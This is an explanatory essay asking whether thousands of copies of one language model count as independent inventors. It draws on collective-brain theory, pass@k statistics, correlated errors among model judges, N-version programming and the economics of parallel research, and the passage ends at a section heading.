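# Do copies of one language model make independent attempts at invention?

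## The claim that copies are extra inventors

A large language model is a program that writes text, and increasingly does work such as programming and research, by predicting one fragment of text after another. Training a model takes much more time and money than running it, so a company that has trained one can run thousands or even millions of instances at once. Each instance is a copy with the same weights (the numbers set by training). Some writers on the future of AI count these copies as additional researchers and expect invention to speed up much as it would if the world gained that many scientists. Whether they are right depends partly on how much the copies' attempts differ from one another.

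Suppose a health charity wants a cheap way to keep vaccines cold in villages without electricity, and asks a thousand inventors for ideas. One has spent twenty years designing refrigerators. Another grew up in a house where porous clay jars kept the drinking water cool. Someone else works on salts that absorb heat as they melt, and another person misremembers a formula and tries a mixture nobody would have tried on purpose. Many of the proposals will be bad and many will overlap, but they will come from a thousand people with different histories.

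Suppose the charity gives the same request to a thousand copies of one model. Each copy can draw on more knowledge of refrigeration, pottery and chemistry than any of the inventors. But the copies all have the same knowledge and tend to use it in the same ways, so nine hundred might propose the clay jar. The charity would then get perhaps a few dozen separate attempts from its thousand copies. The clay jar may still be better than anything the inventors offered, but the number of separate attempts matters if the jar doesn't work and the charity needs another idea.

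### The collective brain

The expectation that more minds yield more inventions is supported by a theory from research on cumulative culture, the process by which people inherit tools and skills, improve them a little and pass them on, until no single person could recreate them in a lifetime. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that inventions come from societies more than from lone geniuses. They describe a society as a collective brain, in which people learn selectively from one another and new ideas emerge from the network as thoughts emerge from neurons.

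Muthukrishna and Henrich name luck, recombination and incremental improvement as the three main sources of innovation. Percy Spencer found the basis of the microwave oven by luck, when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Recombination happens when one person brings together ideas that had been separate. The light bulb is an example of incremental improvement, since at least 22 people had made incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan. A larger population has more lucky accidents, more ideas to combine and more people improving existing inventions, and better connections spread each success further. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite, among other evidence, a comparison of Oceanic islands in which larger and better connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. In modern cities, the number of new patents grows faster than the number of inhabitants.

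Henrich had earlier worked out the mechanism for a single skill in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). His case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, which disappear from the archaeological record more than 3,000 years ago.

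Henrich argues that these skills were lost because the pool of learners had become too small. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Copying is hard, so most learners end up somewhat worse than the expert, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. When there are many learners, at least one will probably surpass the old expert and the skill improves over generations, but when there are few, probably none will and the skill decays. Difficult skills decay first because learners lose more of them in copying. That would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished. Archaeologists dispute this use of population size. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues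 (2016) argue that such models work only under implausible assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts them.

In Henrich's model, a larger population helps only because people who watch the same expert come away with different results. This assumption is the important one for the comparison with copies. Henrich says explicitly that the more learners' inferences differ, the faster the skill improves. He also considers a skill that is hard to copy and in which learners tend to make the same mistakes. Few learners then avoid those mistakes by luck, so it takes a far larger population to maintain the skill. In the extreme case, where every learner draws exactly the same lesson, the best of a thousand learners is no better than a single learner would be.

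Muthukrishna and Henrich list three things that set the rate of innovation: variation, sociality (roughly, how many people one can learn from), and how faithfully people pass on skills. They point out that across 68 countries a wider spread of values and beliefs goes with more innovation, although countries differ in many other ways too. They also warn that a population can be too well connected, because people who all see the same few successes will all copy them, which reduces variety. They think real societies are still far from that point. They expect innovators who have met the same ideas to make the same discoveries. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus and travelled widely among islands before each arrived at natural selection. Copies of one model were all trained on the same text, so they have much more reading in common than Darwin and Wallace did.

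### Counting copies as researchers

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers used to train it could then run millions of instances. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats the definition and asks the reader to picture 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate.

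Amodei's claim about copying is narrower than the slogan. The copies can "act independently on unrelated tasks", or they can work together as people would, perhaps in groups with extra training for particular jobs. "Independently" here means only that no copy has to wait for another, so two copies given the same problem could still have the same ideas. This hardly matters on unrelated tasks, because a thousand copies working on a thousand diseases do a thousand pieces of work, even if each would have approached any one disease in the same way. Amodei expects much of biology to fit this pattern. In his 2024 essay, he argues that many, perhaps most, of the field's major discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time, and that having many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. Extra training for some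 groups could add variety, but it changes the weights, so the groups would no longer be exact copies of one another.

Amodei also has a reason to worry less about variety. A tiny number of researchers made most of these discoveries, often the same people several times over, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. If skill is what counts, many instances of one very skilled mind might do very well. But one of his own examples leaves the matter open. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer biologists might have seen this sooner. It is also possible that many able people with similar training all missed it, in which case a thousand copies of any one of them would have missed it too. For copies of a model, this would be a shared blind spot, a problem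 or idea that every copy misses for the same reason, so that further attempts do not help.

Amodei also discusses sameness, as a safety concern. In response to the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as humans do, he writes that humans vary enormously, while AI systems share training techniques that "may fail in a correlated way", and may even all derive from a handful of original models. He does not apply this to invention, but shared training seems likely to affect what the systems fail to think of at least as much as how they misbehave.

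Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, connects copying to the collective brain. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes a company in which AIs do all the work and managing. Patel writes that once the company has one engineer as good as the best at Google, another copy costs pennies: "Need a thousand world-class researchers? Just spin them up." Patel also quotes Henrich on collective brains, says population size is the key input to how fast a society has ideas, and argues that millions of AIs would give a firm many more chances of lucky mistakes, deliberate experiments and new inventions. The essay is speculative, and Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

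Patel takes the importance of headcount from Henrich's theory but says much less about variation. Some of the features Patel praises would reduce variation, since the firm can run as the product of a single mind and knowledge passes between copies without loss. In Henrich's model, perfect copying keeps skills from decaying, but it also keeps anyone from improving on the expert by accident. Patel does expect some variety, from specialized models that the firm derives from its best ones and from selection among whole teams and companies. Specialized models have different weights, though, so they are not identical copies. Patel gives no reason to think that a thousand identical researchers working on one problem would make a thousand different lucky mistakes.

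### How a model writes

Whether copies would make independent attempts at invention depends on where the differences between them come from. Knowing how a model produces text helps explain those differences. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A copy's context is everything available to it when it writes: the user's prompt, any documents, the results of any tools it has used, and its own text so far. The model uses its weights and this context to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one.

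If a copy's context ends with the words "The best way to keep vaccines cold without electricity is", the next token might (in invented figures) be the start of "evaporative" with a probability of 50%, "phase-change" with 20% and "underground" with 5%. There are tens of thousands of other candidates, most with a probability near zero. Every copy with that context computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. If the software always chose the most likely token, a thousand copies would write nearly identical reports. If it sampled from the probabilities instead, about half would write about evaporation and about a fifth about materials that absorb heat as they melt.

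The model assigns probabilities at every step, so every complete answer has a probability too. A thousand copies given the same prompt therefore make a thousand draws from one pool of possible answers. The draws are statistically independent because no copy's draw affects any other's, but they all come from the same pool, whereas each human inventor draws from a different one. If the clay jar makes up nine tenths of the pool, about nine tenths of the copies will propose it, and an idea with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not turn up in a thousand tries.

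Training determines what is in the pool, and it happens in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Because millions of people wrote that text, a base model can continue a document in many voices, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with suitable replies, so that it answers what the user asks. Preference tuning trains the model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. Researchers suspect this stage in particular of causing mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few types even though many would be valid. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or code that must pass tests, and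 training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers combine and repeat the later stages in various ways.

Amodei writes that models take on a vast range of humanlike "personas" from the text used in the first stage of training, and that researchers believe later training selects one or more of them. He is describing motives and behavior, but if something similar happens to ideas, the copies start from a small part of the variety in that text. Either way, every stage of training acts on a single set of weights, which all the copies share.

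### Where copies can differ

A language model's weights and context determine the probability of each possible next token, and a random draw selects one. Copies of one model have the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the draw or from one of three parts of the context: what the user writes, the material supplied with it, and what the copy encounters as it works.

- Random draws. Two copies with the same prompt part at the first token where their draws differ, and from there each builds on its own text. They may have parted over two ideas, or only over two ways to word the same idea. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely.
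- Prompts and personas. The user can give each copy a different instruction, or a persona, meaning a description of a person whose viewpoint the model should take. One copy can have the part of a potter and another that of a chemist. The model's idea of how a potter thinks comes from the same weights in both.
- Documents. One copy can begin with a folder of refrigeration patents and another with field notes on village storehouses. This is the nearest thing copies have to different educations, though even a very long folder is short next to the trillions of tokens of text that all of them have in common.
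- Results met while working. A copy that can run code or order a laboratory test gets back something that was in neither its weights nor its prompt, much as Spencer got a melted chocolate bar. Two copies with different results have different evidence from then on. But the same weights also propose which test to run, and copies that start out alike may all run the same one.

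## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Copies with the same prompt make independent random draws, so their attempts at any one problem are also independent. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, two copies both fail 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

But the copies share a single success probability, p, for each problem, and p may be 90% on one problem and zero on another. If one copy fails on an unfamiliar problem, that is evidence that p is low there and that the other copies will fail too. Across a range of problems, the copies therefore tend to succeed or fail together. Human inventors also do this to the extent that they find the same problems hard, but each has a separate p.

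Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both kinds of dependence. They analyzed records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and the correlation they attribute to such changes was about 0.0007. Across problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was about 0.40, where 0 means that a model has the same chance on every problem and 1 means that it always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the rest. In records from two larger models on two sets of math problems, this correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61.

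Researchers usually report the result of repeated attempts as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If a model's success probability on problem x is p(x), all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p(x))^k, so pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k over the problems. Because p(x) can't be observed directly, researchers estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts at each problem, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate for a problem, given in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all possible groups of five attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The measure assumes that a checker can recognize a correct attempt. Further training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions.

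### Three teams with the same success rate

Suppose three teams each make ten attempts at each of 100 problems. In every team, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

- Ten specialists make up one team. Each can always solve ten of the problems and never any of the others, and no two specialists know the same ten. Together they solve all 100.
- Another team is ten copies of a generalist model, which has a 10% chance on every problem. At least one copy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, so the team solves about 65 problems.
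- The last team is ten copies of a narrow model, which always solves the same ten problems and is hopeless at the other 90. The team solves ten.

A test that allowed one attempt per problem would give all three teams the same score. Adding 90 more copies would bring the generalist model's team close to 100% but leave the narrow model's team at 10%, because every copy of the narrow model fails on the same problems.

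Real models fall somewhere between the generalist and the narrow model. Bay and Yearick work out the case in which a model's success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the average success rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.5, which is near the middle of what they measured, then by their formula ten copies would solve about 26% of the problems and a thousand copies about 53%. It would take around 19,000 copies to solve 65%, the share that ten copies of the generalist model solve.

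Progress is this slow because the easy problems are solved first. On any single problem with a positive p, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, but the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly those with a tiny p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average of this chance across problems follows a power law if, and only if, enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. Under a power law, each halving of the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor, which is about a thousand in the example above.

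A correlation of 0.5 isn't entirely due to copying. Some math problems are harder than others for everybody, so a team of human mathematicians would show a positive correlation too. Copies have the added disadvantage that they all share any gap peculiar to their model.

### Why a shared success rate solves fewer problems

Two standard inequalities explain the pattern in the three teams. Suppose that p varies from problem to problem with an average of s, and that all n copies share it. On a given problem, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. As a function of p this curve is convex, meaning that it sags below the straight line between any two of its points. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

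average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − s)^n.

The copies therefore miss at least as many problems as they would if p were equal to s on every problem. With two or more copies, the numbers missed are equal only if p is the same on every problem. Suppose there are two problems, and p is 0 on one and 20% on the other. Two copies both fail with probability 100% on the first problem and 64% on the second, which averages 82%. If p were 10% on both problems, the average would be 81%. Bay and Yearick use this argument to show that the textbook formula 1 − (1 − s)^n is an upper limit on the share of problems the copies can solve.

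Now take one problem and let the solvers differ. Suppose n inventors, who don't influence one another, have success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, with an average of m. They all fail with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the product of n non-negative numbers is never more than their average raised to the nth power, so

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − m)^n.

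Two inventors with success chances of 0% and 20% both fail 80% of the time, while two with 10% each both fail 81% of the time. The difference becomes large when one inventor is certain to succeed, because the chance that both fail is then zero.

Differences between problems thus hurt a team, and differences between solvers on the same problem help it. Real teams have both. For two solvers with the same average success rate s, the probability that both fail, averaged over all problems, is

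(1 − s)² + the covariance of their success rates.

The covariance is positive if the solvers find the same problems easy and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. For two copies with the same prompt, it is the variance of p, which can't be negative. Two copies of the narrow model have a covariance of 0.09 and miss 90% of the problems, while two of the specialists have a covariance of −0.01 and miss 80%. But specialists who had all trained on the same ten problems would do no better than the narrow model, so how much the solvers' abilities overlap matters more than whether they are called specialists.

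Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs run side by side in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the two classic models of these joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs from the same development process tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to different processes and found that deliberately using different methods could, in principle, make joint failures rarer than if the programs failed independently.

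Almeida and colleagues tested both ideas on programs by people and by 14 language models. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. For one simple task, they compared pairs whose programs had an average failure rate of one in 10,000. Independent failures would have made a pair 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. Pairs of human programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of model programs about 3,300 times, and pairs with one of each about 6,300 times. Some mixed pools were more reliable than independent failures would have made them. The model programs came from many models and were written in four programming languages, so they were more varied than programs from copies of one model would be.

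On another task, which involved factorials, the result was less favorable to the models. On nearly every one of the 99 tests, more than a fifth of the model programs failed, whereas the human programs had such a high failure rate on only four tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed a requirement such as the exact output format. If so, more programs from the same models would probably have missed it too.

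*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar overlap among programs that AI coding agents had written separately. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 cases of programs failing together would be expected in a million tests, but there were 429. The groups that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different agents and in different programming languages, so varying the agent or language did not guarantee different failures.

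### Henrich's equation

The same issue appears in the theory of cumulative culture. In Henrich's model, where everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person, the average change in skill per generation is

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

*N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity *a* is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and *b* is how much the learners' results vary. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, which builds on the model, describes *a* as systematic error and *b* as unsystematic noise.

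The equation comes from comparing the best new learner with the old expert. Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its peak, the typical learner's result, is a distance *a* below the expert's. The best of *N* learners' results is, on average, *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak. If that exceeds *a*, the next generation has a better expert to learn from.

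Suppose a is seven times b. The skill then holds steady with about 616 learners, improves with more and decays with fewer. With 10,000 separate learners, it improves by 2.8b per generation. If 10,000 copies were so similar that they amounted to only 100 learners, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the skill would decay by 1.8b per generation. Henrich calls N the effective number of learners, but he means the number who interact with one another, which can be larger than a single social group.

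Similarity between copies could also lower b, which would have a much larger effect. If copies made such similar mistakes that b fell by half while a stayed the same, the number of learners needed to keep the skill from decaying would rise from about 616 to about 675,000. The increase is so large because N appears only inside a logarithm, so ten times as many learners add just 2.3b to the rate of change.

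If copies passed a skill to one another without loss, a would be close to zero, and the rate of improvement would be b(0.577 + ln N). That rate is still proportional to b, the quantity that identical weights are most likely to reduce.

### The best of a thousand scores

Many inventions vary in how well they work. One cold box might keep vaccines safe for two days and another for ten, and a charity wants the best design. A simple model treats each design's score as the sum of a part shared by all copies and a part specific to the copy that produced it. Both parts are normally distributed. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance in scores, so r is also the correlation between any two copies' scores.

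The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it does nothing to separate the best from the rest. Only the individual parts do that, and their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is √(1 − r) times that of the scores as a whole. The expected lead of the best of n scores over the long-run mean is therefore

√(1 − r) × standard deviation × e(n),

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a thousand draws, e(n) is about 3.24. If r is 0.75, the square root is one half, and the best of a thousand copies leads the mean by 1.62 standard deviations. Twelve separate inventors would do as well, since e(12) is about 1.63.

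This result assumes that copies and inventors have the same average score and overall spread, that every pair of copies is equally correlated, and that somebody can measure the scores and pick the winner. It also depends on the shape of the score distribution. If scores followed Henrich's Gumbel distribution and the correlation halved the spread among copies, a thousand copies would match about 32 separate inventors rather than twelve.

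The assumption that copies and inventors have equal average scores may be the least realistic one. If the copies' average were about 1.6 standard deviations higher, a thousand copies at r = 0.75 would match a thousand separate inventors. This is a precise version of Amodei's suggestion that skill could matter more than variety. Greater skill can't help, though, if the shared part of the copies' score is very low on the problem at hand.

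### When attempts are averaged

Survey statisticians have a different formula for how much correlated observations are worth. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them is less informative than interviewing five strangers. If n observations have a correlation of r with one another, their average has the same precision as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

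independent observations. This number is the effective sample size. It follows from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)r. However large n becomes, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, because averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared error untouched.

When answers are averaged, this formula makes a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 equivalent to about two independent ones. The same copies are far more useful in a search for an invention if a checker can recognize the one good attempt, because the other 999 don't reduce its value as they would in an average. The table compares averaging and searching with a thousand copies, using the assumptions above for the search.

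| Correlation between copies | Separate inventors with an equally good best score | Independent judgments with an equally precise average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | about 240 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | about 56 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | about 12 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | about 4 | 1.1 |

Bay and Yearick use real records of Llama-3-8B-Instruct making 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition math problems. For estimating the model's average score on such problems, the 10,000 attempts at one problem gave only about as much information as two independent observations. But repeated attempts still raised the share of problems solved, from 27% with one attempt to 98% with 10,000.

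Repeated attempts help much less without a checker. A common substitute is to take the answer that the copies give most often. On the 500 problems that the smaller model attempted 256 times each, at least one attempt was right for 88%, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The vote had settled by about 64 attempts, and further attempts mostly confirmed the most common answer, whether or not it was correct.

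Developers also use language models as judges, and the effective sample size does apply when they average the verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models decide whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times with random sampling. On the set where half the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeated ratings of an item are correlated because they share the same p. A model that is 95% likely to accept a particular wrong answer will accept it nearly every time.

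Even different models often made the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. On the same kinds of task, groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, assuming the people are interchangeable.

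These judges chose between two or three verdicts, so their correlations can't be assumed to apply to open-ended invention, where answers can differ in many more ways. The correlations matter to invention mainly because someone has to decide which ideas to build. If copies of the inventing model also judge the ideas, they may all reject the same good one, and adding more copies won't change that.

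### Measuring the variety of ideas

Calculating pass@k or a best score requires testing the attempts. Researchers can't build and test a thousand vaccine coolers, so they often measure how varied the proposals are instead. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three components of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another).

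The simplest measure is a count of categories. Suppose 900 of a thousand copies propose the clay jar and the other 100 propose 50 further ideas, two copies for each. A person or another model sorts the proposals into 51 categories. The count depends on how finely the sorter divides them, since a jar packed in wet sand and a jar wrapped in wet cloth could be one idea or two. It also doesn't reflect that 900 copies proposed the same thing.

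Entropy over categories accounts for the uneven spread. If a fraction qᵢ of the proposals falls into category i, the entropy is minus the sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ. It is zero when every proposal is in one category and highest when the proposals are evenly spread. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of ideas, which is how many fully distinct, equally common ideas would have the same entropy. In the example, the entropy is about 0.72 and the effective number is about two. If the charity can test every distinct proposal, the count of 51 is more useful, because duplicates are easy to discard. The effective number is a better guide to what the charity would get from a handful of copies.

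Another approach uses embeddings instead of categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers commonly average the distance over all pairs of texts, but this average is a poor guide to the number of ideas. If the ideas are equally common and completely unrelated, it rises only from 0.90 with ten ideas to 0.98 with fifty. Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding measures on data with controlled variety, balance and disparity, and several outperformed the average distance on all three.

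The Vendi score, one of the measures they tested, combines similarity with an effective number. It is calculated from a table of the similarities between all pairs of texts, with every entry divided by the number of texts. The table's eigenvalues (numbers that show how much of its content lies along each independent direction) add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The score is e raised to the power of their entropy. *The Vendi Score* (2022), which introduced the measure, explains that a score of m means a sample is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. A thousand texts therefore score 1 if they are identical and 1,000 if they are completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) compares the score with ecologists' Hill numbers, which express diversity as an equivalent number of equally abundant species. The Vendi score can also give partial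 credit for items that are only somewhat different.

Any measure based on embeddings can pick up differences in wording instead of differences in ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from a task about fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruits and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day. These are almost the same idea, but the similarity of their texts was only 0.37. A model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, because it described both in terms of sensors, tracking and a companion app. The Vendi score has the same problem, and with these similarities it would count the two fruit suggestions as 1.9 ideas and the two gadgets as 1.5.

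People phrase the same thought in many ways, while a model tends to use one style for everything. Deng and colleagues therefore warn that earlier comparisons may have exaggerated how much more varied human ideas are than a model's. They instead sort ideas into categories along three dimensions.

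## How independent human inventors are

No human inventor is fully independent, so it would be unfair to hold copies of a language model to that standard. Human inventors go to similar schools, read the same journals and follow the same fashions. The sociologist Robert Merton thought the lone scientist was a fiction. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argues that scientists who work far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. His evidence is how often they make the same discovery.

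But people also differ in what they know. Each person has only a tiny sample of humanity's knowledge, as Deng and colleagues point out, and no two samples are the same. A birdwatcher who had to invent a fitness product might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migration, an idea few other people would have.

### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any one inventor. Merton, who called such cases multiples, collected 264 of them. In a 1961 paper he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so discoveries made by only one person need a special explanation.

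Merton thought it was a mistake to infer from these lists that most inventors are redundant because someone else would have made the same discovery anyway. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. If a hard problem needs ten able people working on it for a good chance that one will solve it, a funder who cuts nine of the ten grants as wasteful duplication will probably lose the discovery.

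The psychologist Dean Simonton spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples (discoveries that two or more people made independently) and explained them by chance. Suppose many researchers work on a problem separately and each has a small probability of solving it. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k successes is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, where μ is the average number of successes. If μ is 1, about 26% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none. Halving the number of researchers would halve μ and raise the share with none to 61%. Multiples can therefore be common even when each researcher makes a discovery more likely.

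The historical record doesn't fit this model well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's. All four had a long tail: a few discoveries had far more discoverers than expected under a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues conclude that multiples are not independent events. The tail could also come from differences between problems, since μ will be much higher for a problem that is easy or fashionable. The newest collection counts influential papers as versions of one discovery if they displaced the same earlier paper, as Turing's and Church's both displaced Gödel's. This test is loose because two papers can displace the same predecessor in different ways.

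Lists of multiples also don't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. From their answers about current work, Clancy estimates that this happens to about 2.5% of projects. Almost every protein structure that structural biologists work out goes into a single databank, usually before publication, and 2.9% of the proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. Official disputes over who was first to invent something affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

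The rate is higher for work that looks important in advance. The group of related proteins that attracted the most interest had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an overlooked idea has a 2–3% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of backup discoverers if people can see their importance beforehand, and that the ideas at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

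Much of the variety in human research comes from people choosing different problems. Copies that all receive the same question lack this source of variety.

Human researchers' work also becomes more varied when they lose touch with one another. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed partly separate fields. Clancy recounts how Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. The American mathematicians shared a blind spot that the Soviets didn't have, and starting more copies of one model would be like hiring more American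 mathematicians.

### Why separate lines of attack are valuable

Governments and companies often pay for several attempts at the same goal. When the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, it backed five ways of producing fissile material and took four of them into production. Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that opinions about which way was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

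In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson recommends developing several designs in parallel when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Scherer describes an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject, in which an air force wants a new fighter plane. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out well and needs another $50 million and 20 months of work. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The expected total is $90 million and 58 months with one prototype. If the air force builds two in parallel and develops the better design, the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months.

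The second prototype saves money only because the two designs can fail separately. The chance that both turn out badly is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they had the same strengths and flaws, that chance would remain 60%, and the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost without saving any time.

Scherer objects that Nelson overlooked trying designs one after another. If the air force built up to three prototypes in turn and stopped at the first good one, the expected cost would be only $80.4 million, but the work would take 65.7 months. Working in sequence also lets designers learn from each failure. Parallel attempts are therefore most attractive when time is valuable, which is also when an AI company would be most tempted to run thousands of copies at once.

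However, competition may not supply enough variety. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, start from the fact that society usually benefits only from the best result, so it gains almost nothing when a second team makes the same discovery. Society also benefits equally whichever team wins, but the teams have a strong interest in winning because the winner gets most of the reward.

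An example with invented figures shows how this discourages variety. Two labs are trying to solve a problem, and the standard approach has a 40% chance of working. If both labs use it, they either both fail or both succeed and split the prize, so each wins 20% of the prize on average. An unusual approach has a 20% chance of working, whether or not the standard one does. A lab that switched to it would win the whole prize 12% of the time and half the prize 8% of the time, for an average of 16%. Both labs therefore keep to the standard approach, even though the chance of at least one lab solving the problem would rise from 40% to 52% if one of them switched.

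Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competitors choose projects that are too alike under fairly general conditions, in a model with two similar teams. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes the rival more likely to succeed if the team itself fails. This benefits society, but the team gets no reward for it. They conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". They also point out that when researchers of similar ability pursue similar projects, duplicate successes are to be expected even with few researchers. A multiple invention could therefore come from many separate attempts or from a few that were nearly the same.

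Other economic models differ on how competition affects the choice of research projects. One co-written by Squintani (2021) also predicts crowding, with competition drawing too many resources into the problems with the highest returns. *The road not taken*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, concludes that more intense competition between firms increases the variety of their projects and reduces duplication. These are theoretical results, so they can't establish how alike real research projects are.

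A company that runs a thousand copies of one model owns the invention whichever copy makes it. It therefore doesn't face the conflict that Dasgupta and Maskin describe, and would gain from having some copies try unlikely approaches. But a person or a model still has to think of those approaches.

### Pools of ideas

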